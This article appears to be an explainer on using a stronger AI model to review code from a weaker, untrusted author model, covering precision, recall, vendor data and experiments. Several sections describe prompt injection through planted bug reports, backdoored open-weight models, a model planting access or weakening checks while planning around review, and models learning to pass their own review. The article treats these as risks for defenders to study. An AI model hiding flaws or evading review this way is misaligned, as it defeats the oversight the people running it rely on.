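# Using a stronger AI model to review code changes written by a weaker, untrusted one

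## What the arrangement is and why it is used

Code review means reading a proposed change to a program before it takes effect, and the reader is normally not the one who wrote it. AI models now both write and review changes. In one version of the arrangement, the author model is a cheap AI agent, which is a language model that can open files, run commands and edit code by itself. A more capable model, called the reviewer model, inspects the change it writes.

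Code review is much older than AI models. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to the formal inspections that Fagan introduced in 1976, which had assigned roles, checklists and a meeting. Fagan reported that inspections could find up to 80% of errors before testing began. Open-source projects later dropped the meeting and sent proposed changes by email. After 2008, the code-hosting site GitHub popularized the pull request, the form of review that most teams use today.

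### One change, from task to merge

One example is a small change to the search page of OpenLibrary, an open-source library catalogue. Readers can narrow their results by four categories, and a developer asks the author model to make sure every search query includes all four. The bug in this example is real, and GitHub describes it as one caught by Rubber Duck, a reviewer that works inside a coding session. The code and the steps around it are a simplified illustration.

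The author model reads the search code, edits it, runs the tests and opens a pull request, which is a proposed code change submitted for review before it joins the main codebase. The core of the pull request is the diff, the list of lines that the change adds and removes:

```diff
- query["facet"] = "author"
+ for category in ["author", "language", "subject", "year"]:
+     query["facet"] = category
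```

Each pass through the loop overwrites the previous value, so only "year" remains and every search omits the other three categories. The code looks fine at a glance, and the program throws no error.

The reviewer model reads the diff, and usually some of the code around it, and returns its findings. A finding is one reported problem, with its location in the code and an explanation. In this example, the finding is that the last added line overwrites the same key four times and should build a list instead. A review can also have no findings. Copilot, GitHub's AI coding product, makes no comment in 29% of its reviews, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*. If there are findings, the author model revises the change and the reviewer may review it again.

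Then a person or a rule decides whether to merge the change into the main codebase. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* announced a review product that leaves final approval to a person, and the company runs it on nearly all its own pull requests. Other teams let a rule decide, for instance that a change may merge once the tests pass and no serious finding remains open. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review the code at all, while guidelines from the security foundation OWASP and the Debian project require human review of every pull request.

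Suppose the search change has a second flaw, a crash when the reader submits an empty search. The reviewer reports the overwritten key, misses the crash, and flags a correct variable name as wrong. Its recall, or catch rate, is the share of real flaws that it reports, which here is one of two, or 50%. Its precision is the share of its findings that are real flaws, also 50%. If the change is merged with the crash still in it, the crash is an escaped defect.

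The false alarm rate is the share of sound changes that the reviewer wrongly flags, so measuring it requires a set of sound changes. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 pull requests contain one flaw each. The reviewer catches 80 of the flaws and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 sound changes, with one finding per flagged change. Recall is 80%, the false alarm rate is 10%, and precision is 80 out of 170, or 47%. If only 10 of the 1,000 changes have a flaw, the same reviewer catches 8 and wrongly flags 99, and its precision falls to about 7% because there are fewer flaws to find. Precision measured on a test set full of bugs is therefore a poor guide to precision on a codebase where most changes are sound.

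### Capability and trust

A reviewer model has to do two things before a flaw counts as caught. It has to find the flaw, and it has to report it. Finding is a matter of capability. Reporting is a matter of trust, at least when the model has noticed the flaw and could describe it. In symbols:

recall = P(finds the flaw) × P(reports it, given that it found it)

People who test a reviewer mostly see only the share of all flaws it reports, which depends on both how many it finds and how many of those it chooses to report. Suppose one reviewer finds 70 of every 100 flaws and reports them all, while another finds 95 and reports all but one rare kind. On a test made of old bugs, the second reviewer scores 95% and looks clearly better, and the score won't reveal the omission unless the test includes the rare kind. A more capable model finds more flaws, but it isn't necessarily more likely to report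 the ones it finds.

A model is trusted if its overseers judge it unlikely to work against them on purpose, and untrusted otherwise. A model can therefore be untrusted without any evidence of bad intent, and being weak does not make it trusted. Weakness may, however, limit how well the author model can hide flaws in its code. The arrangement relies on the idea that a stronger reviewer should be able to see any flaw the author can construct. It does not address whether the reviewer itself is honest, which is why some researchers prefer the reverse design, trusted monitoring, in which a weaker but trusted model watches a stronger untrusted one.

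### Why not trust the author model?

The most ordinary reason to review the weaker model's code is that the model makes mistakes. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) cites a study by Watanabe and colleagues, which found that 45.1% of merged pull requests from Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had needed additional changes, some of which may have been matters of taste rather than bug fixes. Around the same time, 45% of AI-written code samples failed security tests in a 2025 benchmark by the security firm Veracode, TechInformed reported. Models have improved a great deal since then, so neither figure should stand for a current author model. Mistakes are a shortage of capability, so they would justify a review even if everybody trusted the author.

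An author model can also write harmful code because it follows an attacker's instructions. It reads bug reports, web pages and the documentation of other people's software as text, alongside its user's instructions. An attacker can plant a sentence in that material that reads like an instruction, a technique known as prompt injection. In the catalogue example, a stranger's bug report might say that the fix also requires loading a script from the stranger's website. An author model that adds the script need not have any bad aim of its own. Review helps if the reviewer recognizes that the added line is suspicious, but a reviewer that reads the same bug report is exposed to the same planted instruction.

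Someone may also have tampered with the model itself. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine its behaviour. Anyone able to alter them, during training or by republishing a modified copy, might build in a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger appears, such as a particular company's name in the code. Ordinary testing is unlikely to include the trigger. This risk is relevant to cheap models for writing code because some of the cheapest are open-weight models, which users can download, and a team that downloads one has to trust everybody who handled the file.

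The last reason is the most speculative for a small, cheap model. Developers train models by rewarding outputs that score well, which are not always the outputs they wanted. A model might come out of training with aims of its own and write code that serves them, for example by leaving itself access to a system or weakening a check on its behaviour. It would also have to expect a review of its pull request and plan around it.

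These reasons lead to different kinds of flaws. Mistakes occur where the task was hard or the model was careless. Flaws planted by an attacker or by the model itself tend to be where the reviewer is least likely to look, and they may come with a reassuring explanation. Most of the evidence on AI review concerns accidental flaws, so its catch rates can't be assumed to hold for an author that hides flaws on purpose. The safer guess is that the reviewer would catch a smaller share of those.

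### Why teams split the work

Code review used to keep pace with code writing because reading was faster. An experienced engineer could review a beginner's code in less time than the beginner took to write it, which Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, calls a "happy accident". This is no longer true when agents write the code. Anthropic reported in its review announcement that code output per engineer had grown 200% in a year, and that many pull requests were being skimmed when they needed a proper read.

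Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms and compared those that adopted AI tools earlier with those that adopted them later or not at all. After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. Reviews also took longer, a larger share of changes needed revision, and reviewers wrote more comments. The number of finished tasks showed no clear increase, and the estimates rule out a gain above 12%. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a much larger increase in activity among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. The cumulative effect of AI tools up to autonomous agents was 180% more commits (saved changes to code), but only 30% more releases. The estimates differ partly because Chen and Stratton average over everyone in a firm that adopts, including people who barely use the tool.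 Both studies suggest that the limit is the human work that comes after the code is written, and Chen and Stratton place the bottleneck in code review. Newman and colleagues, who surveyed 2,590 developers at one large company, describe the same bottleneck.

Teams use a weaker model as the author to save money. Fortune (2026) reported that Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. Such bills have made companies reconsider where they need the most powerful models. Plenty of programming is routine, and a cheap model can do it. An author model may take dozens of steps to explore the code, try something, fail and try again. If the expensive model only reads the result, the team pays the higher price for a smaller part of the work.

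Vendors already sell several similar systems. In GitHub's *Project HydraFusion*, software picks a workflow for each task. In one workflow, an efficient model drafts a solution and a quality gate either accepts it or passes the task to a stronger model. In another, a critic from a different model family reads the draft but cannot edit it, and the drafting model revises once. On a benchmark GitHub built from real Copilot sessions, the system scored within 0.1 percentage points of Claude Opus 5, a large Anthropic model, at an estimated 65% lower cost. However, GitHub had tuned the system on the same benchmark, and the result combines all the workflows, so it does not measure what review adds.

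In GitHub's Rubber Duck test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-sized model, wrote the code and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reviewed it. On a set of difficult programming problems, the pair closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 alone. However, GitHub said it chose a model from another family for its different blind spots, not for greater strength. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) does rely on a difference in strength. A cheaper model carries out the task, and a stronger, more expensive one advises it before the code is finished.

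### How common AI review of AI-written code is

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb provide the best public count of pull requests written by AI agents. They searched records of public GitHub activity from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for signatures of AI products, such as a line that Claude Code adds to its work or an account that only the vendor controls. They discarded the 38% of candidate pull requests that lacked such evidence, which left 2,830,284.

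Of these, 248,641 (8.8%) received at least one review from an AI product. In 208,145 cases the product that wrote the code also reviewed it, and in 45,269 cases, or 1.6% of all the agent-written pull requests, a different product did. (The two groups overlap by 4,773.) Growth was very fast from a tiny base:

| Quarter | Reviewed by a different product | Reviewed by the same product |
|---|---|---|
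| First quarter of 2025 | 57 | 40 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 25,492 | 57,080 |

The data for the last quarter of 2025 were incomplete, so the comparison stops there.

The choice of AI reviewer varies with the product that wrote the code. When an AI reviewed Copilot's code, the reviewer was Copilot 95.7% of the time. Code from Claude Code went almost entirely to other companies' AI reviewers. The most common pairing of two different products was OpenAI's Codex as author and Copilot as reviewer.

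Other figures make AI review look far more common, mostly because they count something else. GitHub says that Copilot performs more than one in five code reviews on the site, but that figure leaves out changes that nobody reviewed and includes reviews of code that people wrote. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey, sponsored by the review vendor CodeRabbit, in which 47% of respondents said that their organizations have AI agents review the code those agents wrote, but an organization can say yes to that after reviewing only a handful of changes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on public GitHub get no review from anyone, and that AI agents dominate the reviews that do take place. The share has probably risen since the count ended, because in August 2026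 GitHub began to let Copilot automatically review pull requests opened by bots (GitHub, 2026).

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's totals are lower bounds, because they exclude private repositories and agents that leave no signature. The two researchers looked only at AI reviews, so people may also have been involved where an AI both wrote and reviewed the code. They did not check whether the reviews were correct.

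The most troublesome limit for this arrangement is that a product label does not identify the underlying model. When Copilot reviews code that Copilot wrote, a large model could be checking a small one, and two products from different companies could be running the same model. Even where the models differ, the records do not show which is stronger. The figure of 45,269 is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on how often a stronger model has reviewed a weaker one's code.

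## What the reviewer reads, runs and reports

In the catalogue example, anyone who reads the diff closely can spot the overwritten key. Many flaws are harder to see because they depend on code that the change does not touch. The reviewers that OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub sell are therefore agents that start from the diff and then search the rest of the codebase for evidence.

### From the diff to a finding

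GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse* explains the procedure with a change to an authorization helper, a function that decides whether a user may do something. An invented version of such a change could look like this:

```diff
  def can_edit(user, document):
-     return user.is_active and user.id == document.owner_id
+     return user.id == document.owner_id
```

The author model says in the pull request that the login page already blocks suspended users, so the function doesn't need to check again. The reviewer model first compares the pull request's stated purpose with the diff. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) also describes this step. Copilot also reads linked issues, which helps it detect code that looks reasonable but doesn't do what the project needs.

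Next, the reviewer forms a hypothesis about what could fail. For example, some part of the program might call `can_edit` without going through the login page. The reviewer searches for every call to the function and finds eight. Seven are in pages behind the login. The eighth is in code that handles requests from a phone app, where users log in once and stay logged in for months. The reviewer opens only that part of the file and finds no check for suspension, so a suspended user could apparently keep editing from a phone.

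A reviewer that can run code can test whether a suspended user can edit a document. It creates a suspended user, sends an edit as that user through the app's interface and sees whether the document changes. If the server refuses the edit, there is another check somewhere and the reviewer drops the finding.

OpenAI says its reviewer runs code and tests to confirm behaviour, but review agents seem to do this rarely. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined what agents did at each turn, a step such as opening a file or running a command. Claude Opus 5 executed code in 9.7% of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. Both spent most of their other turns reading and searching.

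Test results help a reviewer only to the extent that the tests are correct. In one experiment in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), six reviewers received results from a project's official tests instead of unchecked evidence. Five then rejected fewer acceptable patches, and two judged every patch correctly. In another experiment, simply telling two models that all tests had passed made no significant difference. Tests that a model writes for itself can also be wrong and so fail correct code.

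At the end, the reviewer ranks its findings and drops the weak ones. In Anthropic's product, several agents look for bugs in parallel, and a verification step filters out false positives before the system ranks the rest by severity. On GitHub, the Codex reviewer posts only findings labeled P0 or P1 in priority, according to OpenAI's documentation. In the example, it would probably report the suspended user's access but not a complaint about the function's name. Earlier versions of Copilot recorded findings only at the end of the review and often lost those from the start, so GitHub now has the agent record issues as it reads.

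### The diff alone or the whole repository

The fastest design gives the model only the diff, perhaps with a few surrounding lines. Such a reviewer couldn't determine whether every caller of `can_edit` checks for suspension, so it would have to leave the possible problem unreported or post a warning that is often false.

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had experienced software engineers grade AI review comments on recent commits from popular open-source projects. With a default prompt and only the diff, GPT-5 made many high-impact comments but also raised many false alarms. When it had access to the repository and could run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. OpenAI then trained a version specifically for review, GPT-5-Codex, whose comments were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant.

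The result is plausible, but OpenAI was evaluating its own product. It also added repository access and code execution together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. In a talk with the same title, Trębacz (2025) added that even very experienced engineers find it hard to judge a comment on code they don't maintain.

Reading the code around a change can reveal older bugs. When Anthropic's reviewer read a change to the encryption code of TrueNAS, a storage system, it found that a type mismatch in adjacent code was silently wiping the cache of encryption keys on every sync. Sometimes even the whole repository doesn't contain enough information to spot a problem. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives the example of a one-line edit that renames a notification from "completed" to "done". The code still compiles, but programs elsewhere that listen for the old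 name stop receiving it. A team can write rules that capture such knowledge in AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for AI agents. In OpenAI's test, reviewers with such rules made 98% of the required findings, compared with 58.3% without them. The test used known violations of the rules, so it measured how well the reviewer applies rules that have already been written. Broad rules tended to produce noise.

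More context can also make a review worse. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) gave eight models either a diff with a short summary or the same material plus related code and test outlines. All eight scored lower with the additions, even though the longest version was only about 500 tokens (pieces of words) longer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.190 to 0.122 on a combined score that rewards recall and precision and penalizes invented problems. However, the models had no tools, and software had chosen the extra material in advance, which is quite different from a reviewer looking up the callers of one function.

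A reviewer with tools can still read too much. GitHub replaced Copilot's review tools with the search tools of its general coding agent. In GitHub's benchmarks, the reviewer then searched widely, guessed file paths and carried everything it had read into the next step. Reviews cost more and caught fewer issues. GitHub kept the new tools but rewrote the instructions, telling the model to start from the diff, search to answer a specific question, and open a file only after identifying the lines it needed. In production, the average review then cost about 20% less at about the same quality.

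*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the simple view that access to the repository helps. It tested models with no added context and as agents exploring the repository through Claude Code. Claude Sonnet 4.5's precision was 8.7% without added context and 39.9% as an agent, but its recall fell from 42.9% to 10.1%. Even among issues that required knowledge of other files, the agent found only 13.8%, compared with 38.6% without added context. The agent wrote about one-twentieth as many comments, so I suspect the difference comes more from how readily it commented than from what it could see.

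GPT-5.2's recall fell from 47.1% to 3.0%, while its precision improved little. Both models are now old. With newer ones, Yang, He and colleagues found that prompts encouraging more exploration improved bug detection by up to 5.8% at 10% higher cost. Repository access makes the evidence available, but the instructions and the harness (the software around the model) affect whether the reviewer finds and reports it.

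### When a finding is worth showing

Every finding costs somebody time to check. Trębacz and colleagues give a rule for deciding which ones to show:

value of showing = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A false alarm here is a single wrong finding. Suppose that a real bug would cost 60 minutes if it escaped, that checking a finding takes 10 minutes, and that a false alarm wastes another 15. If p is the probability that the finding is correct, its value in minutes is

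60p − 10 − 15(1 − p) = 75p − 25

This is zero at p = 1/3. A finding with a 50% chance of being right saves 12.5 minutes on average, and one with a 20% chance loses 10. In general, the break-even probability is the checking cost plus the false alarm cost, divided by the cost saved plus the false alarm cost. It changes a great deal with the type of finding, as these invented cases show:

| Finding | Minutes saved if correct | Minutes to check | Minutes lost if false | Break-even probability |
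|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 60 | 10 | 15 | 33% |
| Same bug, hard to check | 60 | 60 | 15 | 100% |
| Typo in a code comment | 2 | 3 | 15 | None, always a loss |
| Leak of customer data | 6,000 | 10 | 15 | 0.4% |

Checking a finding can plausibly take an hour. Trębacz, whose code Codex had reviewed, recalls dismissing its comments and discovering after an hour of digging that Codex was right. A reviewer can therefore make a finding more valuable without being more accurate, for example by attaching a failing test. Checking also takes less time if the finding goes to the author model instead of a person. At one minute per check, the break-even probability for the ordinary bug drops to 21%. False alarms can still do harm, because an author model that believes a wrong finding may break sound code while trying to fix it.

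OpenAI chose to give up a modest amount of recall for higher precision, reasoning that developers bypass a slow or noisy tool, which then catches no bugs. Developers can raise recall and lower precision by telling the model to share every possible finding, or do the opposite by telling it to report only critical problems it is certain of. More false alarms are acceptable from a checker that scores code during a model's training, since no developer has to read them. GitHub made a similar tradeoff with speed when it adopted a model that made reviews 16% slower but raised the rate of positive feedback by 6%.

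For a dangerous change, the break-even probability is 0.4%, so under the same rule the reviewer should report even a suspicion that is almost certainly wrong. Developers would not put up with a stream of such comments. It makes more sense to use a gate that holds the change until a person or a deeper review has resolved the doubt, because a reviewer that only writes comments lets a change through when it is unsure.

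Meta uses a gate of this sort to decide which changes can skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how it treats changes written by AI. Fixed rules first exclude sensitive code. A separate model then estimates the risk of an incident, and only the safest 20% of changes qualify, or the safest 50% if they come from a source with a good record. Finally, a language model reads the code. It must place every part of the change in a safe category with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10, and any sign of risk sends the change to a person. The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Developers reversed these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate. Much of that difference must come from the gate picking changes that were unlikely to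 cause trouble anyway.

The choice matters more if the author model might hide flaws on purpose. A reviewer may have only low confidence that a well-disguised flaw is real, and one tuned for precision discards low-confidence findings. A product labeled as a security reviewer may favor either precision or recall. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, found that OpenAI's security harness lowered recall by 8.3 percentage points, mostly by reporting nothing, while Anthropic's raised it by 7.7 points at a higher cost.

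### What happens to the findings in practice

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was reviewing more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, and OpenAI also ran it on all its internal ones. Trębacz and colleagues report that it comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex's cloud agent writes entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% lead to a code change, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. More than 80% of the reactions to its comments are positive.

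The 36% is not the share of Codex's changes that contain a flaw, because the reviewer misses some flaws and doesn't report others. The 46% doesn't measure precision either, because a developer may ignore a correct finding, postpone the fix, or edit the code without solving the problem. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) makes the more general point that applying an edit or closing a discussion doesn't show that anyone fixed the flaw. The gap between 46% and 53% could mean that the reviewer is less accurate on Codex's code, or that people care less about changes they didn't write.

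Developers elsewhere have been less receptive. In *Mining Developers' Feedback to CodeRabbit Reviews in the Wild*, Lin (2026) examined 31,073 pairs of reviews by CodeRabbit's agent and developers' responses. Developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%, often because the suggestion was false, redundant or out of scope. The sample contains only reviews that drew a response, so the rates aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's.

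Anthropic's figures for its own reviewer look much better. The share of the company's pull requests that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced the reviewer. The reviewer reports findings on 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, 7.5 on average, and on 31% of those with fewer than 50. A review takes about 20 minutes. Engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but ignoring a wrong finding is easier than marking it, so the true share of wrong findings could be a good deal higher.

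### How recall changes with the token budget

A reviewer's token budget limits how much it can reason and investigate before answering. Trębacz and colleagues collected issues that an earlier review model had found in OpenAI's code and that people had confirmed, then had GPT-5.1-Codex look for the same issues with different budgets. Even with a small fraction of the tokens the author model had spent writing the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious issues. Extra tokens mostly reduced false alarms and improved calibration, which is how well the reviewer's confidence matches its accuracy.

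Finding a flaw in a code change can be much easier than writing the change. An author model may have to try several designs and get every part right, while a reviewer needs only one input that makes the code fail. But showing that a change has no flaws can take as long as writing it, or longer.

The test probably makes small budgets look better than they are, since it includes only issues that a similar reviewer had already found. New discoveries, which a larger budget might produce, don't count. On the bugs that Yang, He and colleagues collected from project histories, more reasoning effort raised one model's catch rate from 36% to 57%, but the reviews cost 23 times as much.

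OpenAI's reviewer found more of the known issues in human-written code than in Codex's code at every budget, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster as the budget shrank. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that flaws in the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to verify, but they did not establish the cause. One possible explanation is that Codex runs commands to check its work before submitting it, which leaves the mistakes that a quick check misses. Another is that a short review repeats the reasoning that misled Codex, and only a longer one tests it.

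The second explanation is plausible because OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write and review the code. Trębacz warns that such a model might learn to write code that gets past its own review. OpenAI checks for this by comparing how often comments lead to changes on Codex's code and on human code, and it considers the reviewer similarly effective on both. But if the reviewer overlooked an entire class of Codex's mistakes, the comparison wouldn't reveal it, because the reviewer would write no comments about them and the 46% would not change. Because one model does both tasks, OpenAI's results also don't show how much a reviewer gains from being stronger than the author.

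## Whether a weaker author's mistakes are easier to find

There are good reasons, each with limits, to expect a stronger reviewer to catch most of a weaker author's mistakes. Checking an answer often takes less work than producing it. A weak author should make cruder mistakes, which are easier to notice. A strong reviewer could often have done the task itself, so it can compare the code with what it would have written.

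### Checking against writing

Factoring is the standard example of a task that is easier to check than to do. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The hard part of code review is thinking of an input that makes the code fail.

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to make a database filter reject any value other than true or false. GPT-5.4 added a guard with the condition `self.rhs not in (True, False)`, along with a test. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the filter still accepts 1. The guard is in the right place and looks sensible unless the reviewer thinks of 1, in which case it can confirm the flaw in seconds.

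Guo and colleagues gave patches like this to reviewers from older or smaller model tiers than the author's, the reverse of the arrangement here. On nine patches that left out required behaviour, the small model Llama-3.1-8B accepted all nine from the diff alone, and GPT-4.1 had a catch rate of 27%. In another test, they deleted a code branch from each of 15 correct patches. Telling the reviewer what was missing raised Llama-3.1-8B's catch rate from 7% to 100%, and GPT-4.1's from 53% to 100%.

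Even a weak model can confirm an omission once someone else has pointed it out. A stronger reviewer is useful mainly because it's more likely to suspect that something is missing, especially if it knows how to do the task.

### How the author's strength changes its mistakes

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested the effect of author strength most systematically. They used 15 models, each as both author and checker, on 4,444 problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. Each model answered every problem 64 times. The checkers then judged a sample of the answers, half of them wrong where possible, without seeing the correct solution.

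Stronger authors made mistakes that were much harder to catch. When Qwen2.5-72B checked mathematics, it rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Rejection rates for wrong answers fell as authors got stronger in all three subject areas and for nearly every checker. Author strength had much less effect on whether checkers accepted correct answers, which most did more than 70% of the time.

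This is probably because weak authors make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves halfway through a solution. Zhou and colleagues had another model look for these errors, and it found fewer as authors got stronger. A strong author might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the answer reads well. The Django guard also reads well despite being wrong.

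A higher catch rate doesn't necessarily mean that fewer flaws escape, because a weak author also makes more mistakes:

escaped defects = author's error rate × (1 − catch rate)

If the weak author gets 40 of 100 tasks wrong and the strong one gets 10 wrong, the rejection rates above imply that about 13 of the weak author's defects (40 × 0.32) and about 8 of the strong author's (10 × 0.83) escape review. At these rates, fewer of the weak author's defects escape only if its error rate is less than 2.6 times the strong author's.

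*Variation in Verification* did not test code, and its models are now old. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did test code. It showed a judge two programs for the same contest problem and asked which was correct. Twelve judges averaged 79.5% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 69.3% on those by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 62.1% on those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, where guessing would score 50%. The two Gemini results fit the pattern, since Pro is the stronger model. However, the benchmark includes a problem for a given author only if that author wrote both a right and a wrong program for it. A stronger author's pairs therefore tend to come from harder problems, so the comparison can't show whether judges score lower on them because the mistakes are subtler or because the problems are harder.

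All of these mistakes are accidental, and an author that hides a flaw on purpose would try to avoid surface errors. A weak model might be bad at this, but an attacker using prompt injection can supply finished harmful code, so the flaw's subtlety would depend on the attacker's skill rather than the model's. The high catch rates for weak authors are therefore little evidence that a reviewer would catch planted flaws.

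### What a stronger reviewer adds

Zhou and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking them, but the benefit depended on the problems' difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, checking accuracy rose steadily with the checker's ability. On hard mathematics problems, it levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o had little advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on very easy problems, on very hard ones, or when the author was strong.

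The checkers' reasoning suggests that this happened because they tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which works only if their own solution is right. When checkers rejected correct answers to hard problems, 39.1% of those rejections contained a mistake in the checker's own solution. Checkers therefore rejected more correct work as problems got harder, but how often they caught wrong work showed no clear trend. A stronger reviewer should help most on tasks that it can do and the author often can't.

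In one experiment, GPT-4o discarded the answers it judged wrong from two Gemma models. On a set of fairly easy mathematics problems, this filtering narrowed the gap between the smaller and larger models from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. Across whole subject areas, it typically closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weak and a strong author. But the filter could choose from 64 attempts per problem, while a code reviewer normally gets one.

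*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models, but again not on code, and also found that better solvers were more accurate checkers. However, strong checkers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, a sign of correlated errors.

In short programs, a reviewer's strength seems to affect how often it raises false alarms more than how many bugs it catches. The six small models in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs, so there was almost nothing left for a stronger model to catch. When asked to explain each rejection and propose a fix, stronger models rejected less correct code. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the programs labeled correct, compared with 18.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Of two Qwen models, the stronger rejected 9.4% and the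 weaker 18.4%. Some of the rejected programs turned out to have real defects, so the true false alarm rates are lower.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found the same imbalance in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Most of the bugs were real mistakes by Qwen2.5-Coder, a weak author by current standards. Eleven of the twelve reviewers missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs. Some reviewers misapplied the rules of the language or invented requirements that weren't in the specification. A bigger model was not always a better reviewer. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged 97.4% of the designs correctly, compared with 93.0% for the larger but older Claude Sonnet 4.6.

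A weak author's mistakes are still harder to spot than artificial bugs made by changing a single operation, such as flipping a comparison. On the same 42 chip designs, the twelve reviewers together missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 artificial ones. Mahmud suggests this is because a model's bug sits inside code written to look right, while an artificial bug is one visibly odd symbol. Tests that use artificial bugs may therefore make reviewers look better than they are.

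### Two models in six arrangements

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, directly tested a stronger model reviewing a weaker model's code. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, all published after both models' training data ended. Each model wrote a draft solution to each problem on its own, then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but could not run code. It had to return a complete program, which could be the unchanged draft, and hidden tests determined whether that program was correct.

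Working alone, Claude solved 91.4% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved 71.6%, so Claude was the stronger model on this benchmark. "Fixed" below counts failing drafts that passed after review, and "broken" counts passing drafts that failed after it.

| Author | Reviewer | Pass rate | Fixed | Broken | Adjusted p-value | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 91.4% | | | | $0.226 |
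| GPT-5.5 | None | 71.6% | | | | $0.190 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | 0.001 | $0.443 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | 0.022 | $0.312 |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | 1.000 | $0.389 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | 0.046 | $0.382 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose outcome changed. If Claude's review were equally likely to fix a GPT-5.5 draft or break one, a split as uneven as 26 to 5 would occur about twice in 10,000 experiments. Adjusting for the number of comparisons raises this to about once in 1,000. The damage GPT-5.5 did to Claude's drafts is only just significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference between the two mixed pairs, 89.7% against 82.8%, is not significant (adjusted p = 0.14), so the experiment doesn't establish that either order of the two models produces better code.

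Both reviewers fixed a much larger share of the failing drafts written by the weaker author, GPT-5.5. Of its 33 failing drafts, Claude fixed 26 (79%) and GPT-5.5 itself fixed 21 (64%). Claude produced only 10 failing drafts, and each reviewer fixed 3 of them. Ten drafts are very few, though, and the problems Claude failed to solve were probably harder, a limitation that also applies to *CodeJudgeBench*. At least one of Claude's 26 fixes didn't involve finding a bug, since Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the test software from reading the program.

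Much of the improvement did not require a stronger reviewer. GPT-5.5 gained 12.9 percentage points by reviewing its own drafts and 18.1 when Claude reviewed them. Claude gained nothing from reviewing its own drafts. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude already checks more of its work while writing, which would fit the 86 seconds it took per task, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern on tasks other than coding. Qwen3 models checked their work unprompted in 96% of their answers and gained almost nothing from a separate self-check, while older models such as Llama 3 checked unprompted in only 1% to 2% of theirs.

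The arrangement compares least favourably on price. Claude, the stronger model, solved 106 problems alone at $0.226 each. With GPT-5.5 writing and Claude reviewing, the pair solved 104 at $0.443 each, about twice the price, and took 26 seconds longer per task. GPT-5.5's drafts cost 84% as much as Claude's, so using it as the author saved very little. A much cheaper author would change this comparison.

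### Rewriting a draft and reporting a flaw

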